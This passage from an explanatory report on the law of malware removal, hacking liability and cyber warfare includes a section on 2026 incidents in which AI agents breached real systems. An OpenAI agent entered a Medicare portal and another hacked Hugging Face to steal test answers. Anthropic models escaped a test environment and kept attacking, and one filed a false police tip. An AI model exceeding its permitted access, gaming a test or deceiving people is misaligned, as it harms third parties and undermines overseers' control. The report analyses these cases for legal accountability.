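The FBI logged in to each web shell with the shell's password, copied the shell as evidence and sent a command that deleted only that file. Agents had tested the command on one of the FBI's own servers and briefed an outside expert. The warrant barred them from copying anything else or changing how the servers worked. They did not install Microsoft's patch or look for other malware, so a cleaned server could still be vulnerable. The U.S. Department of Justice warned owners of this in *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*.

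Criminals used the Emotet botnet to install ransomware and other malware on computers they had infected. In January 2021 a foreign police force took control of some of its servers and replaced a file that infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The new file changed Emotet's encryption keys and its list of servers, so the computers contacted the police instead of the criminals. It did not remove malware that Emotet had already installed.

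Police found about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, more than 45,000 of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). Foreign officers had changed a file on a foreign server, so the FBI may not have needed a warrant. It applied for one "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court regarded the operation as a joint venture.

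**PlugX** is malware that spread between Windows computers on USB sticks. The FBI attributes it to hackers paid by the Chinese government. The version discussed here received its commands from a single internet address. French police gained control of the server at that address, and the security company Sekoia.io found that the malware already had a command to delete itself.

The FBI tested the command and confirmed that it did not affect legitimate files. Each time an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French police asked for its internet address and sent the command only if the computer was in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* lists the files and settings that the command would delete. All of these are on the computer itself, so an infected USB stick could apparently reinfect it.

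| | Exchange, 2021 | Emotet, 2021 | PlugX, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Southern District of Texas | Middle District of North Carolina | Eastern District of Pennsylvania |
| Warrants | One | Three, then an application for a fourth | Nine, the last expiring on 3 January 2025 |
| US machines reached | Hundreds of servers | About 2,000 by 19 February | About 4,258 computers and networks |
| What changed | Web shells deleted | Emotet's keys and server list replaced | PlugX deleted |
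| Notice to owners | Afterwards, by FBI email or through internet providers | Police recorded internet addresses so that they could notify victims | Afterwards, through internet providers and public notices |

The PlugX totals come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that Sekoia.io arranged similar clean-ups in ten other countries after agreeing a legal framework. These clean-ups reached 5,539 internet addresses.

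In each of these clean-ups, the police sent commands through the malware's own communication channel instead of releasing a worm, so the commands reached only machines that were already infected. The Welchia worm had to search for machines and break into them, which caused much of the traffic that overwhelmed networks.

### What critics and courts have said

Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help* defended the Exchange operation by comparing web shells to armed bombs criminals have hidden on private property. Police who learned of such bombs would go in and defuse them, especially if the owners could not find them. The comparison explains why the FBI did not wait for each owner's consent, but it exaggerates the urgency, since the FBI applied for its warrant more than five weeks after Microsoft's warning.

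In *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, Edgar (2024) calls such operations "mass hacking of Americans by their own government", though he praises their results. He quotes the legal scholar James Dempsey, who wrote that the government had "crossed a Rubicon" in the Exchange case by entering the computers of people it did not suspect of anything.

Edgar mainly objects that a search warrant is the wrong instrument. A judge asks whether there is probable cause to believe that the computers contain evidence or tools of crime. The judge hears only from the government and does not have to consider whether the operation could go wrong. If probable cause is enough to delete malware, a future government could use the same theory to delete encryption or file-sharing software that it considered criminal.

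It would first need a wider rule, because the current one covers only damaged computers and those whose location someone has hidden. Edgar accepts this but points out that the rule has already been widened once.

Edgar also accepts that voluntary methods have limits. In 2011 the FBI asked internet providers to warn customers infected with the Coreflood botnet. The number of infected American machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000, but not to zero. He therefore wants Congress to authorise clean-ups of hijacked devices if they do not interfere with legitimate functions or copy other data. Courts could seek independent technical advice, and the government would have to report any mistakes.

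The Exchange and PlugX operations came close to meeting these conditions. But the FBI tested its commands voluntarily, and Just Security concedes that no rule requires the government to weigh the risks before it applies for a warrant. Edgar's statute would require such care.

Magistrate judges have approved the clean-ups, but the main appeal rulings on mass remote searches come from prosecutions of visitors to Playpen, a website for child abuse images. The FBI took over the site in 2015 and used one warrant to send tracking code to visitors' computers. Several courts found the warrant invalid because it reached beyond the judge's district. They usually let prosecutors use the evidence anyway, because the agents had acted in good faith. The Fifth Circuit joined eight other appeals courts in taking this approach in *United States v. James Ganzer, Jr* (2019).

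The 2016 rule solved the district problem but did not resolve Edgar's objection. The Playpen defendants could challenge the warrant because prosecutors used the results against them. But the owner of a cleaned server faces no charges, learns of the search afterwards and has probably benefited from it, so appeals courts may not get a suitable case for a long time.

### The operations of 2026

In April 2026 the FBI sent commands to home and office routers that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had hijacked for espionage. The GRU had changed the routers' DNS settings, which determine where a device looks up the addresses of websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the commands collected evidence of the GRU's activity and reset those settings. iTnews reported in *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* that the commands reached thousands of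 routers without the owners' prior knowledge. This went further than the Exchange operation because the FBI reconfigured the routers themselves instead of only deleting an intruder's file.

On 31 August, American and European authorities disrupted Sality, a botnet at least 23 years old. Its infected computers passed commands directly to each other, so they had no central server for the authorities to seize. The security company CrowdStrike studied the malware and used this design to cut more than 15,000 computers off from the operators, according to *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026).

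In November the FBI and its partners removed Gootloader, malware that gave ransomware gangs a way into victims' networks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that the operation cleaned more than 100 servers under court warrants. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation helped identify infected systems and notify victims.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

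Japan's parliament has debated these powers and written them into law, as Edgar wants Congress to do. On 16 May 2025 it enacted legislation on "active cyber defence", and the government plans to have the full system running by 2027, according to Science Japan. One new law covers cooperation with companies and the use of internet data. Another amends 18 existing laws, including those on the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*.

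In Japan, specially appointed police officers called cyber harm prevention officers may enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad. The police handle most cases. The Self-Defense Forces handle more complex and organised attacks, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Japan passes cybersecurity law granting powers for preemptive defense*.

Digital Watch's *Japan approves preemptive cyberdefence law* reports that a new independent panel must approve monitoring and countermeasures in advance. In an emergency, the police may act first and notify the panel afterwards. The government may analyse technical data, such as internet addresses and message times, from traffic that crosses Japan's borders, but it may not read messages or monitor purely domestic communications.

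The American warrants mainly cover victims' computers inside the United States, whereas Japan's law targets the servers behind an attack, wherever they are. Japan's approval of an operation does not bind the country where the server is located, so that country could complain that Japan had violated its sovereignty. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) goes further and argues that entering a foreign server could be a pre-emptive act of war, which overstates the likely effect of disabling one criminal's server.

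### Bills to let companies hack back

American companies have no comparable power. In 2017 Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let victims of hacking enter an attacker's computer. He reintroduced it in 2019, but neither version got out of committee.

The 2019 bill would have given the victim of a persistent intrusion a defence to criminal charges under the CFAA. The victim could have entered the attacker's computer to find out who was responsible, disrupt the attack or study the attacker's methods. The victim would first have needed to notify the FBI and receive an acknowledgement, but not approval. The defence would not have covered destroying other people's data or breaking into an innocent intermediary's computer, and anyone harmed could still have sued.

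Supporters argued that the police can investigate only a fraction of attacks and that a victim is often the first to see what an intruder is doing. Sality ran for more than two decades and CrowdStrike helped end it, which lends this argument some support. Opponents feared that companies would misidentify attackers, damage bystanders' systems and provoke foreign governments.

The risk to bystanders is the most serious of these objections, because attackers often work through other people's machines. The first layer of Emotet's servers consisted mostly of hijacked websites whose owners apparently didn't know. Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon hid behind old home routers. A company that traced an attack to its source would usually reach another victim first. The bill barred companies from breaking into such machines, which would have protected bystanders but left many victims unable to trace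 the attack further.

Companies can also go to court or work with the police. In 2020 Microsoft won a federal court injunction that helped it disrupt the Trickbot botnet. Going to court is slower than hacking back, but a judge considers the plan before anyone acts on it.

### Could anyone release Mender lawfully?

Like Welchia's author, the researcher who wrote Mender has neither the owners' permission nor legal authority to act without it. The Graves bill would not have helped her, because she is not the victim of an attack and the routers do not belong to an attacker.

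The FBI would struggle to use Mender too. Rule 41 covers computers that someone has already damaged, but many of the routers are only vulnerable. A warrant could cover the ones that criminals have infected, but the FBI would probably have to remove Mender's ability to copy itself. The PlugX team checked that each computer was in the United States before sending the command, but a self-copying program could enter a router in Canada or one that nobody had infected. The FBI would also want to know why the patch sometimes fails. In the Exchange and PlugX cases, it told the court that its commands had caused no harm in tests, but it could not say that about Mender.

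If the panel approved, Japanese police could act against a router that attackers were using, but probably not against one that was only vulnerable.

The researcher has simpler options if she gets permission. She can report the flaw and send her patch to the manufacturer, which can install it through an update system that owners have agreed to use. She could also run Mender for a company that asks her to repair its own routers, provided she restricts it to a list of the company's addresses. Mender might even lawfully copy itself between listed routers, because the company has agreed to each one. She should still limit how fast it works, since a worm meant to repair the Navy's network slowed it down.

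## AI agents and criminal law

Hacking offences depend on what a person intended or knew. Because an AI agent plans its own steps, it can enter a system that nobody told it to enter. This happened several times in 2026, while AI companies were testing agents or using them for research. Each intrusion had a victim, but perhaps nobody committed an offence.

### The intrusions of 2026

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then entered a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

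OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it deleted data or kept a way back in. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past test and training runs. The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

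Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive and ordered a forensic investigation (Open Magazine, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*). In September, *Australia steps up response to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) described a law enforcement response as possible. A government review later called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" (PM&C, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*). It also found that the government's own procedures were designed for malicious attacks and did not suit this kind of incident.

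OpenAI had disclosed a more serious intrusion in July. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an agent running on an unknown model had breached some of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The company had been testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, and the agent broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

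On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and other models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reported that the models had entered the systems of three organisations and that two of the organisations had not noticed.

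Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes a further group of cases that the company considers much less severe. In these cases, Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and reached data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

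IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one of these cases Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, told a local police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in a homicide case. The model left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, and the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

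Neither the companies' accounts nor the press coverage mentions criminal charges over any of these incidents.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

In the public cases, one company built the model, ran the agent and set the task, but in everyday use different parties often do these things. Suppose a hospital's purchasing officer asks an agent what suppliers charge for surgical gloves. A small software firm runs the agent as a service, using a model from a large developer. The agent enters one supplier's private price database and copies it.

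The officer never mentioned that database, but this alone would not protect her. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the intent to gain access need not be directed at any particular computer. A jury convicted Robert Morris over his 1988 worm even though he did not choose the individual machines it entered. But Morris meant his program to enter strangers' machines, while the officer expected the agent to look only where it had permission. That matters because British law requires her to know that the access is unauthorised, and American law requires her to intend unauthorised access.

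A user who watched an AI agent break into a database and then gave it the same task again would be in a worse legal position than one who had no such warning. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a person believed that a fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. The user could be easier to convict under German law. Its access offence requires intent, but a court can find intent if the user recognised that a break-in was a real possibility and accepted it.

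Recklessness means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. In computer crime, it mostly concerns damage. American, British and Australian law all punish people who recklessly damage data or impair a system, but the prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intended the unauthorised access, or knew that the act or change was unauthorised. Someone who let a powerful agent act freely and merely took the risk that it would break in does not commit these offences.

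**Negligence** means failing to take reasonable care, whether or not the person noticed the risk. It is not enough for a hacking conviction in any of the four countries. The Netherlands has an unusual offence of negligently altering or erasing data, but it applies only if the data is seriously harmed. It would not cover an agent that copied a price list or read statistics from a Medicare portal.

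| | State of mind for unauthorised access | Is recklessness enough? | Is negligence enough? | How a company becomes liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intent | For damage, after intentional access | No | Through an employee who commits the crime at work, partly for its benefit |
| Britain | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | For impairing a system, if the person knows the act is unauthorised | No | Through its most senior people |
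| Germany | Intent, including acceptance of a known risk | Not a separate category | No | No criminal liability; a fine if a manager offends or fails to supervise staff who do |
| Australia | Intent to cause access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | For impairing data, if the person knows the change is unauthorised | No | Through staff, with intent sometimes shown by a culture that tolerated the offence |

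The facts in the last column make it difficult to prosecute the software firm. Companies are generally liable for crimes committed by people, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention comes close to describing the firm's fault. It requires countries to hold a company liable if poor supervision allowed someone to commit a hacking offence for the company's benefit. But the offender must be a "natural person", which excludes software.

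Prosecutors have somewhat more legal options in Australia. Under the federal Criminal Code, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so an employee who starts an agent might count as causing the intrusion. If managers had ignored earlier break-ins, a court could also attribute intent to the company based on its culture. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent and knowledge, and a first accident would rarely provide enough evidence.

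The software firm is more exposed to criminal liability than the purchasing officer because it can see what the agent does for all its customers. If its records show repeated break-ins and its managers keep selling the service unchanged, they will find it hard to deny that they knew about them. The model's developer is less directly involved in the break-in and may never see the task, especially if the firm runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Britain's offence of supplying a tool that someone is likely to use for crime does not help prosecutors here if the officer did not know about the break-in, because she then committed no crime for the developer to foresee.

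#### Applying this to the companies

The Medicare breach resulted from an ordinary research task. To convict anyone at OpenAI of unauthorised access, a prosecutor would need evidence that the person meant the agent to break in or knew that it would. The delay in telling the victim angered ministers most, but it would not help the prosecution, because any offence was complete on 19 June and hacking laws contain no general duty to notify victims.

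In the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's July cases, the companies wanted their models to attack something, but only within a test. A mistake about the target normally defeats the claim that a person knew the access was unauthorised. Leaving a test connected to the internet looks more like negligence, by Anthropic, its partner or both. A specialist quoted in Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* said that people who give an AI system a goal and let it choose the means "should not be surprised" when it exceeds their intentions. That is a good argument that the harm was foreseeable, which matters for a civil negligence claim but does not prove intent.

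A model's reasoning does not by itself prove a person's guilty state of mind. Anthropic reran one of the July incidents after editing the transcript to give Mythos 5 stronger hints that its targets were real. The model continued the attack, even though its reasoning stated that real harm had become more likely. A person who did this would be at least reckless. But courts do not try software, and a prosecutor cannot simply attribute the model's reasoning to an employee who had not read it.

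Some of the October cases fall outside hacking law for a different reason. A police tip form is open to everyone, so filling it in is not unauthorised access. Laws against false reports usually require the person to know the report is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew the model was sending one.

Since July 2026, every large developer has known that a capable agent may leave its test environment and enter someone else's system, so companies will find it harder to claim surprise in future. In Germany, a manager who accepts that risk and proceeds might have the intent required for an offence. In Britain and Australia, knowing that agents sometimes break into systems probably still does not count as knowing that a particular agent will.

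### Malware that consults a language model

When criminals build a language model into their malware, they still intend the intrusion, and the model only supplies some of the details. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described an early example called LameHug, which was emailed to Ukrainian officials. It collected information and documents using commands written by Qwen, a general-purpose Chinese model, rather than carrying a complete set of its own. CERT-UA linked it to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

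In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which used a language model to write the scripts for a ransomware attack. It turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University. In November Google described PromptFlux, an experimental program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus products would not recognise it.

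People who use autonomous malware to enter or damage a system commit the ordinary offences, even if a model chose the exact commands, because they intended the intrusion. It is harder to determine whether the program itself is an illegal tool before anyone uses it, since the treaties cover only programs designed or adapted "primarily" for crime.

A general-purpose model fits this test badly. Qwen's developers designed it to write code of all kinds, and LameHug used it unchanged. The rest of such a program can be short and unremarkable, since it mainly sends prompts to the model and runs the commands it returns. Some of LameHug's prompts would have looked normal coming from a system administrator taking inventory of a computer. The harmful commands do not exist until the model writes them, and they may differ each time. A defendant could therefore argue that the model is a general-purpose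 product, the rest of the program is harmless, and the prosecutor is relying on code that does not exist yet.

A court can examine the program that somebody built around an AI model, including the prompts, or written instructions, that the program sends, without having to classify the model itself. SentinelLabs, a research group at the security company SentinelOne, observed in 2025 that this kind of malware usually has to carry its prompts and the access keys for the model, and used both to search for samples. A judge can understand a prompt for ransomware more easily than machine code. Where the prompts are bland, as with LameHug, the context can show the program's purpose. LameHug was disguised as an official file and sent what it collected to the hackers. This approach also fits the German Constitutional Court's reading, which requires the author's criminal intention to be objectively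 apparent.

This reply is convincing for a finished piece of malware. It is weaker if the program fetches its prompts from a server each time it runs, because an investigator who seizes the file may find little evidence in it. It is hardly convincing when a criminal types a request into an ordinary agent, because the agent remains a general product and the conversation is the only evidence of purpose. Prosecutors would then have to charge an attempt, a conspiracy or the intrusion itself. But a model retrained specifically to write malware would be a program "adapted" for crime.

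PromptLock also shows that code may reveal little about who wrote it or why. ESET had a sample of working ransomware but did not know that academics had written it for research. A gang that made an identical program to extort hospitals would have committed the treaty offence, but the researchers would not have, because they did not intend anyone to use theirs for crime.

### Whether people who run agents need a new duty

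The Australian government published the review's 18 recommendations on the Medicare breach on 10 November 2026 and accepted all of them. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". They also include a request for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government separately promised AI safety standards with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no new duty.

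Under Australia's proposed offence, an AI company could be guilty if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable precautions. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that no other country has legislated such liability. The idea comes from Britain's Bribery Act 2010, under which a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent it. In August, Carolino's (2026) *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for ‘failure to prevent’ modern slavery* reported that Australia was already consulting on a similar offence for modern slavery.

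葉 (2026) explains in *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* that the AI version would go further than the British law because it would not depend on an existing crime such as bribery. Paying a bribe is already illegal for a person, but if no person has committed an offence, parliament would have to define the harmful conduct and decide whether a false police tip belongs in the same category as a stolen database.

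There is a good case for leaving the criminal law unchanged. It already covers people who use agents to attack others, including those who let the agent choose the victim. It can also cover managers who knowingly let their agent keep breaking into systems. Victims of an accident can sue for negligence, and regulators can impose fines without having to prove a crime. The EU's AI Act relies on such fines, which can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. The known intrusions of 2026 did limited damage, and Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor, although he called the incident "completely unacceptable".

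Prosecution might also discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review, and it might have been less eager to conduct one if the findings could have led to a criminal charge. In Taylor's *Humans or robots?* (2026), the Australian criminal lawyer Avinash Singh doubts that criminal law is equipped to hold companies accountable for behaviour that may be unpredictable. The government also has to consider investment. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes how hard it is for the government to punish poor safety while keeping AI companies interested in Australia.

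Supporters of a new duty can answer that the present rules reward ignorance. A company that studies its agents closely and learns that they break into systems comes nearer to criminal intent than one that never checks, which is merely negligent. Singh says that no Australian offence covers harm by AI "without human intent or negligence". For hacking the gap is wider, because even a grossly careless company commits no offence if nobody intended or knew about the intrusion.

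A civil claim is a poor substitute if the victim does not know that anything happened. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. The developer usually holds the only full record of what the agent did. The review similarly states that AI developers can see their models' behaviour and emerging risks better than anyone else.

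The evidence from 2026 supports a duty to report more strongly than a new crime. A deadline for telling victims would have addressed the twelve weeks OpenAI took to tell them, and a company can meet a deadline even if it could not have predicted the intrusion. An offence of failing to take reasonable precautions could cover the worst carelessness, such as running an agent with its safeguards off and nobody watching. Parliament would need to specify the precautions, because neither courts nor engineers have a settled standard yet. It could also protect companies that report promptly, so that they have less reason to ignore intrusions.

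Any such law also has to identify who must comply. Australia's proposals target AI companies, which makes sense for the known cases because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents. But a hospital or a small firm can now download an open-weight model, give it tools and run it as an agent without the developer's knowledge. Only the organisation running that agent could limit its access, record its actions and warn a victim, so a duty that applied only to developers would not cover the organisation able to do these things.

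## When malware is an unlawful weapon in war

Without a treaty ban on malware, a military lawyer has to apply the general law on weapons and attacks. The analysis has five steps, most of which match rules in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*:

1. Is there an armed conflict, and is the operation part of it?
2. Is the malware a means of warfare (Rule 103)?
3. Is its use an attack (Rule 92)?
4. Is it indiscriminate by nature (Rule 105)?
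5. Is this particular use indiscriminate or disproportionate (Rules 111 and 113)?

The main treaty behind these rules is Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but its core rules on attacks bind them as customary law. The Tallinn experts first applied those rules to malware in Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* kept their rules and commentary with some changes and renumbered the rules.

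Michael Schmitt, the American law professor who led the first two editions of the Tallinn Manual, is also directing the third, according to the University of Reading. The CCDCOE has invited outside experts to suggest changes, but Tallinn Manual 3.0 had not appeared by December 2026.

### Armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies only during a war. A war between states begins when one uses armed force against another. A war within a country requires sustained fighting that involves organised armed groups. Lawyers disagree about whether malware alone could start a war. A worm that blew up a power station plausibly could, but states have not shown that they would treat the loss of data or a computer failure the same way.

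The operation must also be connected with the conflict. A gang that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom commits an ordinary crime, even in a country at war. Without a war, the peacetime rules between states apply, although a government may already have to review malware it is preparing for a future war.

### Weapon or method

Rule 103 defines the means of warfare as weapons and the systems that go with them, and the methods as the tactics and techniques of fighting. CCDCOE's *Scenario 22*, a hypothetical case in its online Cyber Law Toolkit, describes an army that uses thousands of hijacked computers to flood an emergency service's network with traffic. The hijacked computers are the means, and flooding the network is the method.

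Malware is a cyber weapon if someone designs, intends or uses it to injure people or damage objects. Boothby (2013), in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, adds that a program capable of causing such harm does not become a weapon if an army uses it only to gather information. Soldiers who mapped an enemy network with a commercial penetration-testing framework would therefore not be using a weapon, but they would be if they used the same copy to wreck a water treatment works.

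Jeffrey Biller and Schmitt argued in 2019 that code is never a weapon. They reasoned that a weapon causes harm directly, whereas code only sends instructions to a machine, which then does the damage. They would treat every cyber capability as a method of warfare, although Schmitt had edited the manual that classes some of them as weapons.

Boothby, a retired British air commodore who also worked on the manual, accepts that cyber operations cause harm indirectly. Malware changes data, which disrupts a service, which harms the people who depend on it. He regards the malware as acting on everything in that chain. His view is easier to reconcile with the rest of the law, which judges malware by its consequences. The *Oslo Manual*, another restatement by experts, records that states also differed over terms such as "cyber means of warfare".

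This dispute does not help a state that releases an uncontrollable worm, because Rule 105 prohibits indiscriminate methods as well as indiscriminate weapons. It mainly affects whether the state had to review the worm before releasing it.

### What counts as an attack

Rule 92 defines a cyber attack as a cyber operation, "whether offensive or defensive", that is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers almost any intrusion. The experts based the definition on Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary".

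The experts defined violence by its consequences. An operator who floods a valley by changing the settings on a dam's control system has carried out an attack, even if the computer still works. An operation blocked by a firewall is still an attack if it would otherwise probably have caused such harm. Spying is not an attack. Most of the experts thought that planting malware with a delayed destructive effect was an attack from the start, but some thought it became one only when the malware activated.

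A defensive purpose does not stop a cyber operation from being an attack. Suppose an army at war releases Mender, the hypothetical worm that patches routers, in enemy territory to stop enemy hackers from hijacking routers there. The release is an attack if the army expects the patch to ruin a significant number of old routers.

This classification matters because the main rules protecting civilians apply only to attacks. Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians in any military operation, but they have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage only when they plan an attack.

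#### Loss of function

Malware often stops a system from working without breaking anything. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether this is damage, and states have not agreed since. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), the law professor Rain Liivoja arranges the views from narrowest to broadest. The table below adds some of their supporters. Each view includes the ones above it.

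| What makes an operation an attack | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Injury, death or physical damage | Israel, Denmark, some Tallinn experts |
| Loss of function that requires someone to replace physical parts | Most Tallinn experts, Ukraine's defence ministry |
| Loss of function without physical damage | France, Ireland, Japan, Costa Rica, Austria, the Red Cross |
| Harm to data, even if the system still works | Germany; Pakistan, for data essential to critical infrastructure |

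Most states have not taken a side on whether "attack" should be read broadly or narrowly. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, found 24 states that had mentioned the meaning of "attack" in their published positions. Of these, twelve favoured a broad reading, six favoured a narrow one, and six had not chosen.

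Some positions are hard to classify. Britain, Australia and the Czech Republic compare a cyber operation's effects with those of conventional force, an approach Biggio and Kastelic treat as a narrow reading. Biggio and Kastelic also put New Zealand in the narrow group, because it counts loss of function only when it is equivalent to the result of a conventional attack. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* puts New Zealand in the broad group, based on the same sentence in its position. The United States tells states to consider the nature and scope of the effects, whether physical or not, but does not draw a firm line.

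Israel argues that attacks have always required physical damage. Armies have jammed radios and governments have imposed economic sanctions without anyone treating these as attacks, and Israel sees no special rule for computers. Ireland replies that this narrow reading could let an army disable a civilian electricity, banking or communications network without following essential rules that protect civilians.

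Ireland's objection is strong, since whole societies now depend on such networks. But Israel is right that not every interruption can be an attack. France counts a temporary failure as an attack only if the other side must act to restore the system, such as by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. Knocking a propaganda website offline does not count. Costa Rica goes further and includes any disabling of a system, however brief, and the encryption of data by ransomware.

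The 2023 attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, shows why the threshold matters. About 24 million subscribers lost service for two days, and bank terminals and systems that relayed air-raid alerts stopped working. Ukraine's defence ministry has been writing guidance that counts loss of function if it requires new physical parts. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the ministry's international law division, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026) that the attack plausibly meets this test. She identifies no parts that the company had to replace, so the attack fits the French test more easily than her ministry's.

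#### Data

A related question is whether data is an "object". If it is, deleting civilian records can be an attack by itself, and an army may not target them unless they serve a military purpose. If it is not, deleting them counts as an attack only if it injures someone or damages something physical.

Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 states with a position on whether data is an object. Seven, including France, Germany, Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica, treat it as one. Israel and Denmark do not, and two others want further study. Israel relies on the traditional understanding that an object is something visible and tangible.

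Scholars are also divided on whether data can be an object. Ori Pomson and the majority of the Tallinn experts have defended a narrow reading of the term. Heather Harrison Dinniss and Kubo Mačák have argued that it can include data. Boothby takes a middle view, under which data counts as an object when the targeted system cannot operate without it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that the question of whether the law protects civilian data is unresolved. However, it argues that letting armies delete essential civilian data, such as medical files, tax records and bank accounts, would defeat the purpose of the law. It takes a firmer position on loss of function, and considers an operation designed to disable a computer an attack, whether the attacker uses a bomb or code.

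Biggio and Kastelic use malware that erases data to illustrate the disagreement. In their example, an army targets the control system of a power grid that supplies two data centres. One runs military simulations, and the other stores civilians' social security records.

In the first version, the army expects fires in both buildings, so everyone agrees that the operation is an attack. On the narrow view, the commander weighs the damage to the civilian building and its servers but not the loss of the records, which counts only on the broad view. In the second version, the malware erases the data without starting a fire. On the narrow view, this is not an attack, so the commander must take constant care but does not have to weigh the loss of the records against the military advantage.

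The broad view protects civilians better, because people may need their social security records more than they need a particular server. But it would also burden armies, which would have to find out what a data centre stores before disabling it.

### Indiscriminate by nature

Rule 105 prohibits a cyber weapon that no one could use lawfully because it would strike military and civilian targets without distinction. A weapon can break the rule because users cannot aim it at a specific military objective. It can also break the rule because they cannot limit its effects as the law requires, even if they aim it at a proper target.

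The Tallinn experts wanted to prohibit weapons that are essentially "shots in the dark", where nobody can predict whether they will hit a military target. They did not require great precision. A worm that damages any computer it reaches would fail this test, but one that checks each computer and causes harm only if it finds a particular military system can pass, even though its author did not select the individual machines.

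The experts gave the example of malware that can target a specific military network but inevitably spreads into civilian networks and harms them, in a way the attacker cannot control. That malware would be unlawful however carefully the attacker chose the first target. Malware is not unlawful by nature if the attacker can limit its effects in some circumstances, for example by using it only on a network with no outside connections.

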